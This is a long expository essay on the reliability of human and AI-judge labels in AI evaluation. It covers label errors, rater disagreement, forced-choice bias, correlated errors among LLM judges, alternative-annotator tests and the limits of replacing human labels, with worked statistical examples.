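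Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check read "She is the nominee in 2016". The original label was "inconsistent". The models gave a 98% probability that the text was consistent, and the experts agreed.

Wrong labels made up 6% of the sample in the cleanest dataset and 21% in the worst. But the models disagreed with far more labels, between 17.5% and 39% of each sample. Across the four datasets, the experts sided with the models in only about 46% of the disagreements. Replacing every disputed label with the models' label would therefore have added slightly more errors than it removed.

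The models were much more reliable when confident. When they gave a different label more than 95% probability, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. To test whether this was good enough to improve training, Nahum and colleagues took a separate set of examples, reversed or removed the labels that the models confidently contradicted, and trained smaller models on the result. Performance rose by up to 4%. Reversing or removing the same number of labels at random brought no such gain, so the improvement came from choosing the right labels to change.

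The language models also scored higher against the corrected labels. GPT-4's score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the researchers changed labels only where the models, including GPT-4, had disagreed with them. Every change therefore moved the labels towards the models' verdicts.

The study also provides evidence of careless rating. Nahum and colleagues deliberately hired crowdworkers with minimal qualifications to label 400 of the examples, three workers to each. Even after the researchers rejected clearly invalid work, the kappa between workers was 0.07, barely above chance. They note that trained crowdworkers may do better. Not all of the disagreement came from carelessness. The two experts reached a kappa of only 0.49 before they discussed their differences, and 0.85 afterwards.

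Whether a language model applies a standard consistently is less certain. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 stayed fairly consistent with themselves when the prompt was reworded, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.75, but a small Llama 3 model's kappa was only 0.22. These figures measure each model's agreement with itself, not its accuracy. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* that even GPT-4's choices between two subtly different answers could split about evenly over repeated trials. Averaging over several models and prompts helped in Nahum and colleagues' study, but a developer who calls a judge once per pair doesn't get that benefit.

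### Checking preference labels

Preference labels are harder to check than the accuracy of a summary, which can be checked against the source text. Yeh and colleagues took 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a widely used collection of human comparisons, and had three members of their lab relabel each pair. Like the original raters, they could choose either answer, but they could also say that both were good or both were bad.

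In 25% of the pairs, the relabellers preferred, by majority vote, the answer the original rater had rejected. In another 25%, they said both answers were bad.

One of the reversed labels looks like a simple mistake. A user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else the assistant would recommend. The original rater chose a reply that offered to invent a board game over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

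Many of the pairs with two bad answers show the effect of a forced choice. In one, a user asked whether to rob a neighbour late at night, and both replies helped with the plan. The rater had to choose one, so her label becomes evidence that the chosen reply was better, although she may have thought both were terrible. An AI judge that has to make the same choice will produce the same misleading label, perhaps more consistently. Letting the judge or the rater reject both answers or score each separately helps.

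The 25% figure for reversed labels is weaker evidence of error than it appears. The relabellers often disagreed with one another (kappa of 0.46). They were also judging other people's conversations, whereas the original raters in this dataset had made the requests themselves and so knew what they wanted. One user asked for more things to do in San Diego and chose a reply suggesting Legoland and the zoo over one suggesting shopping and craft beer. A relabeller who reverses that label may not know which activities the user prefers.

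Yeh and colleagues also looked at why the relabellers disagreed. Plain mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the low-agreement pairs, while subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds for the same criterion accounted for 94%. Plain mistakes could still be common in the dataset, because an obvious mistake wouldn't divide the relabellers. Most such mistakes would be among the pairs whose labels they agreed to reverse, which this breakdown leaves out.

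In earlier work, Yeh and colleagues found that a committee of reward models could identify human errors by disagreeing with the original labels. Models trained on the cleaned data did significantly better than models trained on the original data. But the committee misses any mistakes that its members share.

### Prejudices that raters share

Taking a majority vote among raters, or building a model that copies their judgements, does not correct an error that most of them share. Goldberg's own paper quotes this objection from a 1965 book by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser. They pointed out that if several judges misunderstand the value of a piece of information in the same way, a model built from their judgements will misuse it too.

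The majority-vote example shows how much this matters. Suppose again that each rater is right on 75% of pairs, but raters share a bias towards confident answers. On 80% of the pairs, the bias has no effect and each rater is right 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each rater is right only 15% of the time.

| Raters voting on each pair | Right, with independent errors | Right, with a shared prejudice | Right on the pairs the prejudice affects |
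|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 15% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | about 80% | nearly 0% |

The vote still improves accuracy overall, but it also makes the prejudice more consistent. On the affected pairs, 15% of labels are correct with single raters, but only 3% are correct with a majority vote of five. In the standard reward model, an 85% preference for the confident answer corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7, and a 97% preference to about 3.6. Later training amplifies the larger gap. A judge that copied the majority would have the same effect, even though it made fewer mistakes than any of the raters.

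Goldberg's data contain an error of this kind that remained after pooling. Averaging the judgments of 29 clinicians removed nearly all of their individual noise and raised the correlation with the diagnoses to 0.35. The best weights for the same 11 scores reached 0.46, though that figure is slightly inflated because Goldberg fitted the weights to the same patients. Most of the gap exists because the clinicians as a group gave some scales too much weight and others too little, so asking more clinicians with the same training wouldn't have closed it.

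A defender of AI feedback can reply that the human labels already contained the prejudice. In the table, the copy is right on 80% of pairs and the single rater on 75%, so the copy is still an improvement on average. This reply is fair if overall accuracy is what matters and the judge really is a copy. It is less convincing if the errors fall on one group of people, such as users who write in a dialect that raters look down on. The inconsistent raters would have served those users better, because some raters occasionally got those pairs right.

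The reply also depends on the judge having no biases of its own, such as a preference for length. Studies that use disagreement to find errors can't easily detect errors that the models and the human raters share. Nahum and colleagues' experts reviewed only the labels that differed from the models' labels, so when the models and the original rater made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed in the corrected dataset.

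### When a changed answer is a change of mind

The argument for correction also needs a way to tell a slip from a real change of view. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes.

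Each session contained 60 pairs. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Answers were least stable in cases with reasons on both sides.

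This seems at first to support the view that AI feedback corrects inconsistent raters. A judge that always predicted a participant's usual answer would disagree with up to a fifth of her labels on the harder cases, each time restoring her usual choice.

But carelessness is a poor explanation for many of these changes. All 404 participants had passed every attention check. People who took longer or weighed more of the features changed their answers slightly more often, whereas quick answers should have been the least stable if haste were the main cause. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is "not just 'random noise'".

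Their finding that people changed their answers more often on difficult cases doesn't establish this on its own, because random noise would produce the same pattern. When two patients seem almost equally deserving, a tiny fluctuation is enough to change the choice, but it has no effect when one patient is clearly ahead.

Changes over time are better evidence that more than noise is involved. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but directionless noise shouldn't produce one. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 participants who were least stable on both of the study's measures, the error rate rose over time in three of four tests. Noise alone would make these participants' choices hard to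 predict, but no harder in the fifth session than in the second.

About half of the participants belonged to groups whose decisions tended to become simpler as they relied more and more on whatever they thought mattered most. Suppose a woman begins by weighing patients' life expectancy, drinking and criminal record, but by the fourth session considers only life expectancy. Her early answers are the better guide to her values if she is tired and saving effort, but her later answers are better if she has decided that a patient's past shouldn't count. A judge trained on all of her sessions would give the criminal record less weight than she did at first but more than she does now. If she has changed her mind, the judge would be "correcting" her towards a view she has rejected.

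A judge trained on everyone's choices may also miss what is distinctive about each person. Keswani and colleagues trained one language model, GPT-2, on choices pooled from all the participants, and compared it with small neural networks, each trained on one participant's choices. The pooled model made more errors in every group of participants, including the most stable. The two kinds of model also differ in design, so pooling may not be the cause. Still, judging labels against a common pattern would wrongly count the labels of people with steady, unusual views as errors.

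Keswani and colleagues doubt that choices alone can distinguish reflection from fatigue, since both can produce the same choices. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, and suggest showing some participants where their answers to repeated cases contradict each other. A rater who sees that she answered the same case differently on Monday and Thursday can say whether she made a mistake or changed her mind, whereas an AI judge would have to guess.

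## The view that many ratings have no single right answer

Keswani and colleagues suggest showing raters where their own answers contradict each other, which helps when a rater is inconsistent. It doesn't help when two raters read carefully, would answer the same way next week, and still disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a reply is fair. People who take this kind of disagreement seriously doubt that many questions about toxicity, offence, tone and fairness have a right label for raters to miss or a standard for AI judges to drift from. Both of the previous arguments depend on these assumptions.

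*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. Plank accepts that some questions have one answer, such as whether a photo contains a bird, but says others don't. If someone asks "Everything ok?" and a friend replies "I'm just mad at my agent", reasonable people could take that as a yes or a no. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the two sides can't both be right. She treats slips of attention as errors, not label variation.

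This view predates AI judges. Plank traces one version to Aroyo and Welty, whose 2015 CrowdTruth work treated people's labels as a range of reasonable interpretations. She also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied people's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) makes a more sweeping claim in its title. The objection to the terms "error" and "drift" requires only Plank's narrower claim. The broader claim would not rule out error by itself, because people can still misapply a category they invented.

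Label variation has at least two sources, which call for different remedies. Suppose two raters see the comment "Nice one, genius" without the rest of the conversation. One reads it as teasing between friends and the other as an insult. Showing them the whole thread would probably resolve the disagreement. But if the comment mocks the founder of a religion and both raters understand it, more context won't resolve their disagreement, because one thinks religion is fair game and the other thinks the mockery is toxic.

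### Siding with the majority on a divided question

Suppose 60% of people would say that a comment is toxic and 40% would say that it isn't. Two people picked at random give the same answer if both say yes or both say no:

$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

If 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. A judge that always says yes agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so it scores higher than a random person would, even though it never gives the minority's answer. A judge that reflected the split by saying yes at random 60% of the time would agree with people only 52% of the time.

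If a share $p$ of people, more than half, say yes, the always-yes judge's lead over a second human is $(2p-1)(1-p)$. The lead peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when people split 75 to 25. This judge would also do well on the replacement test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed, because a judge scores better on that test by being closer to the majority than a randomly chosen rater is.

Whether this does harm depends on what the verdict is for. A website has to leave a comment up or take it down, and following the majority is a reasonable rule. But the site might want to remove anything that a third of people find toxic. A judge that always sides with the majority can't be used for this, because it labels a comment "not toxic" whether 40% of people find it toxic or only 2% do.

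Training on human labels doesn't preserve the minority view much better than training on an AI judge's labels. Under the training pressure used in the earlier examples, an answer favored by 60% of the human labels would become 98% of the trained model's answers. The objection that an AI judge erases the other 40% is therefore partly an objection to preference training itself.

The example also shows that when a question has no single right answer, a judge can still be wrong about how many people give each answer, such as the 60% who say yes. Plank describes tests that compare the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. By that standard, a judge that puts the split at 95 to 5 has misjudged people, and it would be drifting if its estimated splits moved steadily away from the real ones. The objection refutes the idea that each contested item has one correct label,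 but drift and improvement still have a meaning as long as someone specifies whose answers make up the spread.

### Marking every reasonable answer

Even a full count of people's answers can mislead if the form makes each person choose only one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied items for which a single rater may consider more than one rating correct, which they call rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms hide it by using forced choice. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable. The researchers call the options a rater marks her response set.

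An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out how a considered view becomes a tick on a form:

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ gives the share of people who, on careful reflection, would accept each possible set of answers. $E$ adds mistakes, such as overlooking an option. $F$ describes how people who accept several answers choose one when they have to, and $O$ is the resulting share of votes for each option. But infinitely many values of $\theta$ can produce the same votes. A 60–40 result could mean that everyone has a firm view, or that most people think both answers are fine and lean slightly one way.

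A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 40% of raters choose "toxic" and 60% choose "not toxic". Let $s$ be the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If $s$ is 0.3, the share of people who find "toxic" a reasonable label is

$$0.4 + 0.3\times 0.6 = 0.58$$

A site that removes comments when at least half of people would accept the label "toxic" should remove this one, although most raters voted "not toxic". One judge might consider only "not toxic" reasonable and choose it, while another might accept both labels but choose "toxic" when it has to pick. The first judge scores higher in forced-choice testing because it matches the majority vote. But the second is closer to the raters' views about which labels are reasonable, and it would lead the site to remove the comment, as the site's rule requires.

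Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks to see how often such reversals could occur. They selected judges by their agreement with people, then checked how well those judges performed practical tasks, such as deciding which outputs to block. The judges selected using forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The earlier version compared eight judges on a toxicity task. Mistral Small was the best, but forced-choice agreement ranked it seventh. In an example on Guerdan's code page for the final version, OpenAI's o3-Mini was the best judge, and forced-choice agreement ranked it fourth. The size of the drop is therefore not a stable finding, but in both cases the standard test would have led a developer to choose the wrong judge.

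This is partly because language models handle items with no single right answer very differently. On a task judging whether summaries were fluent, estimates of $s$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the judges. Picking a judge by one forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo being chosen over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

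The main weakness of the experiment is that nobody asked the human raters to mark every reasonable answer. The researchers had only people's forced choices, so they simulated the response sets using values of $s$ in the range they had measured for the judges. The results show that forced choice can badly misrank judges if people are about as flexible as language models. The problem is smaller if people rarely accept a second answer. When the simulated $s for human raters was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one measure comparing the full spread of forced choices did almost as well as response sets.

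The remedies take little enough work to be worth trying anyway. Developers can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information.

### How many raters a divided question needs

A small panel's ratings often don't show that people are divided on a question. The table shows how panels of different sizes would rate the comment that 60% of people call toxic, if the raters are a random sample.

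| Raters on the panel | Chance that most say "not toxic" | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 11 | 25% | under 1% |
| 25 | 15% | close to 0% |

With three raters, more than a quarter of panels would be unanimous, and a researcher who saw one of those panels would have no reason to suspect that the comment was contested. A judge that disagreed with the panel would seem to simply be mistaken.

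Researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied the same problem by simulation, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They built a simulator that imitates human rating patterns and calibrated it on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They then used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount, and checked which combinations of items and raters could reliably detect the difference. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

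That figure doesn't apply to every purpose. The Decoder reports that researchers who only want to know how often a model matches the majority should have a few people rate each of many items, while those who want to know how people divide need fewer items and many more raters for each. In either case, about 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if the researchers balanced items and raters sensibly.

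*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. Single ratings therefore suit someone choosing between systems, but they can't show whether raters disagree about a document. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, a comparison based on the average size of a model's errors needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most test sets contain.

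The number of responses needed per item also depends on the simulation's assumptions. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), resampling the ratings differently cut the requirement from 100 responses to 40 on two measures. "More than ten" is best taken as a rough minimum for contested questions.

Asking an AI judge the same question ten times is not a reliable way to learn how a population's ratings would divide, because the variation in its answers comes from the model's own randomness.

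### Whose answer counts

Some raters are on a panel because of what they know. If a hospital asks a radiologist whether an X-ray shows a fracture, an AI judge that finds fractures more reliably could reasonably take over the task. Other raters are there because the outcome affects them. According to the argument from standing, greater accuracy can't entitle a judge to replace these raters. Suppose a bus company asks 20 wheelchair users whether its chatbot's replies sound patronising. A judge might predict their answers almost perfectly, but the company would still need to ask them, just as a good poll doesn't remove the need for an election. The wheelchair users have to live with the chatbot, and they can change their minds or tell the company that it has asked the wrong question.

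Kraus and Kroll (2025), who work at Cisco, make a related but more practical argument in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They say that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test the model on data that represent those users' preferences. They also want researchers to ask themselves how they know that their raters represent the relevant population. A judge that predicted the users' preferences perfectly might meet the requirement for representative data, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that the users have a right to be asked.

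The argument from standing does apply to some existing preference labels, such as the one from the user who preferred Legoland to craft beer. She had asked the question herself, so a judge that overruled her would be wrong about her wishes even if most visitors to San Diego prefer beer. But she has no special authority over what the model should recommend to anyone else.

The argument is much weaker for most crowdwork, because developers seldom choose crowdworkers to represent anybody. OpenAI's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts, and academic studies often rely on whoever is nearby, such as Dsouza and Kovatchev's computer science students. If a developer replaces raters like these with an AI judge, the people affected by the model lose little say, because they had little to begin with. The argument supports recruiting different raters more than it supports keeping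 the current ones.

Recruiting a representative sample wouldn't be enough either. Suppose wheelchair users make up 10% of the bus company's customers, and 90% of them find a reply patronising, compared with 5% of everyone else. In a perfectly representative sample, only 13.5% of raters would object, and a majority vote would approve the reply. The company would have to look at the wheelchair users' answers separately and decide how much weight to give them. It would also need enough wheelchair users to see how they disagree among themselves, which makes the requirement of ten or more raters per item considerably more expensive.

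### Separating noise from signal

Not every odd label on a subjective task is a sincere opinion. Inattentive raters still misclick and skip instructions, and a wheelchair user who reads the wrong reply has made an ordinary mistake. Kraus and Kroll argue that some disagreement on subjective tasks is always noise, so researchers should not keep every label as equally valid. They also deny that such labels are arbitrary. People's answers reflect their beliefs and experience, which are often what a developer needs to learn about.

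Their proposal starts by placing the task on a three-step scale, which they take from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999):

- Manifest content is there on the surface, such as how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document. Disagreement almost certainly means that someone has made a mistake, so researchers should correct it.
- Latent pattern content allows clear instructions but still leaves some ambiguous cases, such as a photo of something hard to identify. Researchers should expect some reasonable disagreement and record it.
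- Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Researchers should keep the whole range of answers.

The next step is to remove as much noise as possible before collecting the main set of labels. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study. The researchers then look at each disagreement in the pilot and ask whether a clearer instruction would resolve it or whether it depends on personal judgement.

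They also warn against pushing raters too hard to agree. They retell a story from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein about UCLA researchers who were sorting television programmes by violence. The researchers worked so hard to get raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with that result. A developer could make the same mistake by tightening a rubric until an AI judge and the human raters always reach the same verdict. Adding a "maybe" option, as Guerdan and colleagues suggest, is safer because it doesn't require anyone to define toxicity more narrowly.

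The scale classifies whole tasks, however, and most of the difficulty lies with individual labels. Even after a careful pilot, a single "not toxic" label among nine "toxic" ones could be a mistake or the rater's real opinion. Plank calls telling the two apart an important challenge and notes that researchers have largely overlooked work on detecting errors. Repeating a few items and letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable would help. A rater who marks only "not toxic" both times probably means it, whereas one who marks both labels each time doesn't really disagree with the majority.

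## What agreement figures can and cannot show

Asking a rater the same question twice can show whether she stands by her answer, but not whether it is right. Most studies of AI judges skip this check and report only how often the judge and rater agree. That figure doesn't show which of them is more accurate, even on questions with a single right answer.

### One agreement rate, many explanations

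Suppose a judge and a rater answer yes-or-no questions. The judge is right with probability $a$, the rater with probability $h$, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

$$ah+(1-a)(1-h)$$

When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The judge's share of wins is

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

If the judge is right 90% of the time and the rater 80%, they agree on 74% of items, and the judge is right in 69% of the disagreements. If the two accuracies are swapped, agreement stays at 74%, but the judge is right in only 31% of the disagreements. Other combinations of accuracies also give 74% agreement.

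| Judge right | Rater right | Agreement | Disagreements the judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| 85% | 85% | 74% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 31% |
| 74% | 100% | 74% | 0% |

Correcting for chance with kappa doesn't help, because kappa also stays the same when the judge and the rater trade places.

An AI judge's accuracy can't differ from a human rater's by more than the share of items on which they disagree. If they agree on 98% of items, their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. If they agree on 74%, the gap could be as large as 26 points in either direction.

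Adjudication supplies the missing information. If the judge wins a share $w$ of the disagreements, then

$$a-h=(2w-1)\times(\text{share of items in dispute})$$

In the first example, the judge is right in 69% of disputes, which cover 26% of items, so it is 10 percentage points more accurate overall. This calculation holds even if the two make related mistakes, because an item on which they agree counts equally for or against both. Researchers can therefore find out which is more accurate by checking only the disputed items, although they won't learn how accurate either one is. They do need to know the right answers to those items. Nahum and colleagues' experts could check the source text, but there is no such reference for whether a reply was tactful.

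### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

A third source of labels can reveal how accurate all three are, without any reference labels. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general method for this in 1979. The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions, independent mistakes, and sources that are equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. For each pair of sources, let $c$ be twice their agreement rate minus one. Then the accuracy of the first source follows from

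$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose the judge and the rater agree on 74% of items, as before. A second rater agrees with the judge on 66% and with the first rater on 62%. The three values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the right-hand side is $0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$. Its square root is 0.8, so the judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the first rater and 70% for the second. It assumes that each source is right more often than not, because sources that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would produce the same agreement rates.

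Dawid and Skene's full method handles more labels and more raters. It starts from provisional answers, such as majority votes, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with them. It gives the more reliable raters more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

The method fails when the sources share errors. Suppose two AI judges and one human rater are each right 80% of the time. The rater's mistakes are independent, but the judges' mistakes have a correlation of 0.39. The judges will agree with each other on about 81% of items, and each will agree with the rater on 68%. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates that the judges are 89% accurate and the rater 73%. The judges' shared mistakes raise their agreement with each other, which the formula treats as evidence that they are more accurate than the rater. Collecting more labels from the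 same three sources would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

### How independent are AI judges?

The correlation of 0.39 in that example comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as wrong when it differed from the label most of them chose. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

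A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

Nine judges therefore gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never provide more information than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent judges.

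The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Dawid and Skene's method and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when Kohli gave them access to the right answers.

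When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. So a human rater who disagrees with all nine is more likely to be right than if the judges were independent.

People also share errors, but less than the judges do. By the same measure, Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets. Some of the judges' "errors" may also be reasonable readings, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people were most divided. Even so, the judges' votes would be no more independent.

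### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Shared habits can make AI judges look more reliable than people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 reason through freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For 22 of the cases, three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's and scored how thoroughly the model covered each of four legal steps. Three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, did the same.

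Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle several raters and give credit for near misses. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges were consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgement.

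The students agreed more closely than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were 4s and 5s, which lowers alpha just as one dominant label lowers kappa. The judges spread their scores more widely, which probably raised their alpha. On a separate rating of conciseness, the judges no longer had an advantage, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with the students' 0.11.

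Noise in the students' scores also limits how high the correlations could have been. If one rater's scores have reliability $\alpha$, the average of three raters has reliability

$$\frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha}=\frac{3\times0.09}{1+2\times0.09}\approx0.23$$

Even a judge that perfectly captured everything the students' scores had in common would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{0.23}$, or about 0.48, with their average. Compared with that ceiling, 0.33 looks fairly good and 0.16 still looks poor. This calculation is rough because alpha isn't exactly the kind of reliability the formula calls for, and an alpha from 22 cases is imprecise. Still, it means that the judge's weak correlation with human scores partly reflects how little the human raters agreed with each other.

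Where the two groups found fault is better evidence of a systematic difference. The students saw the most serious problems in the last step, which asks whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it, which asks whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. Random error in the students' scores is less likely to explain this difference. Even so, both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose a prompt could have used either group's scores.

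### The Alternative Annotator Test

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit varies with the task.

The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with this by putting a person through the same comparison as the judge. It works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as she did, and how many gave the same label as the judge.
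2. Work out how often the judge matched the others at least as well as she did, and how often she matched them at least as well as the judge.
3. Check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than hers, after subtracting an allowance from hers because AI labels are cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

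In the only one of the ten datasets on which no model passed, experts compared two chatbots' conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to writing preference labels. A pass can also mean very little. In one set of ratings, which scored whether summaries were consistent with their sources, 89% of the scores were 5s, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered "5" would pass. They suggest giving the rarer scores more weight.

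Calderon and colleagues also proved that the best possible judge on their test would always give the raters' majority vote for labels and their average for numerical scores. A judge can therefore gain an advantage by representing the group better than a single member does, but not by being right when most of the group is wrong. In that case, it at best ties with the rater who was set aside, and if the wrong answer leads by two votes or more, it loses to every rater who gave that answer.

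A shared prejudice can make raters much less accurate. In the earlier example, each rater is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but on only 15% of pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident, and these make up a fifth of all pairs.

| Who labels the pairs | Right | Agrees with a randomly chosen rater |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 75% |
| Another human rater | 75% | 81% |
| A judge that copies the majority of very many raters | 80% | 89% |

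The judge that copies the prejudice scores best, while the perfect judge scores worse than an ordinary person. With three raters, the excluded rater would score higher than the perfect judge on about 12% of items and lower on about 7%, so the judge could pass only because of the allowance for its lower cost.

This problem affects more than one test. Omar and colleagues designed a successor for datasets in which different people label different items. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. In their main experiment, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the model limits every test that relies on human labels.

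Tests of this kind can work well when raters' mistakes are mostly independent. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, which contained photographs with known labels, a typical person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement reaches an alpha of at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. The alpha for the law students' thoroughness scores was below 0.1.

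Replacing the human standard with reference labels removes the limitation. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that uses reference labels and makes no allowance for cost. It counts how many people the model beats, because comparing it with their average can mislead. For example, a model that scores 70 on an exam beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but only one of them individually.

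### How much human labelling a judge can save

A correction like Xia and colleagues' lets a developer use fewer human labels, even with a flawed judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on this reduction in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. As Kohli summarises the result, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

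A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly and would need 1,000 human labels to find out precisely enough. With unlimited labels from a judge, the best simple correction reduces this to

$$1{,}000\times(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Say the model is right on 90% of questions. The judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of right ones, so the judge is right 90% of the time too. That sounds like an excellent judge, but half of its rejections are mistakes, and $\rho^2$ is only about 0.44. The developer still needs about 560 human labels.

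A judge that is clearly stronger than the model it grades can replace more human labels. The limit matters most for the newest models, because a developer with the most capable model has no stronger judge to grade it. The result also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it shows how many of them a judge can replace but not whether they should be the standard.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from mistakes

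When an AI judge and a human rater disagree on a factual question, researchers can settle who is right by finding out the answer. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of a rater's behaviour is enough to work out what she values.

They start by granting the observer perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. They call this her policy, $\pi$. Two hidden things produce it. One is a reward function, $R$, which says how much she values each action in each situation. The other is a planner, $p$, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases, slips and limitations. Together they must produce her behaviour:

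$$p(R)=\pi$$

The first result is that every reward function fits the person's behaviour. For any $R$, however absurd, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$. Observing the person therefore rules out no values. Together with an earlier theorem by other researchers, this implies that someone who acts on her behalf without further assumptions risks serious error. Whatever they do, some set of values that fits her behaviour makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing they could have done.

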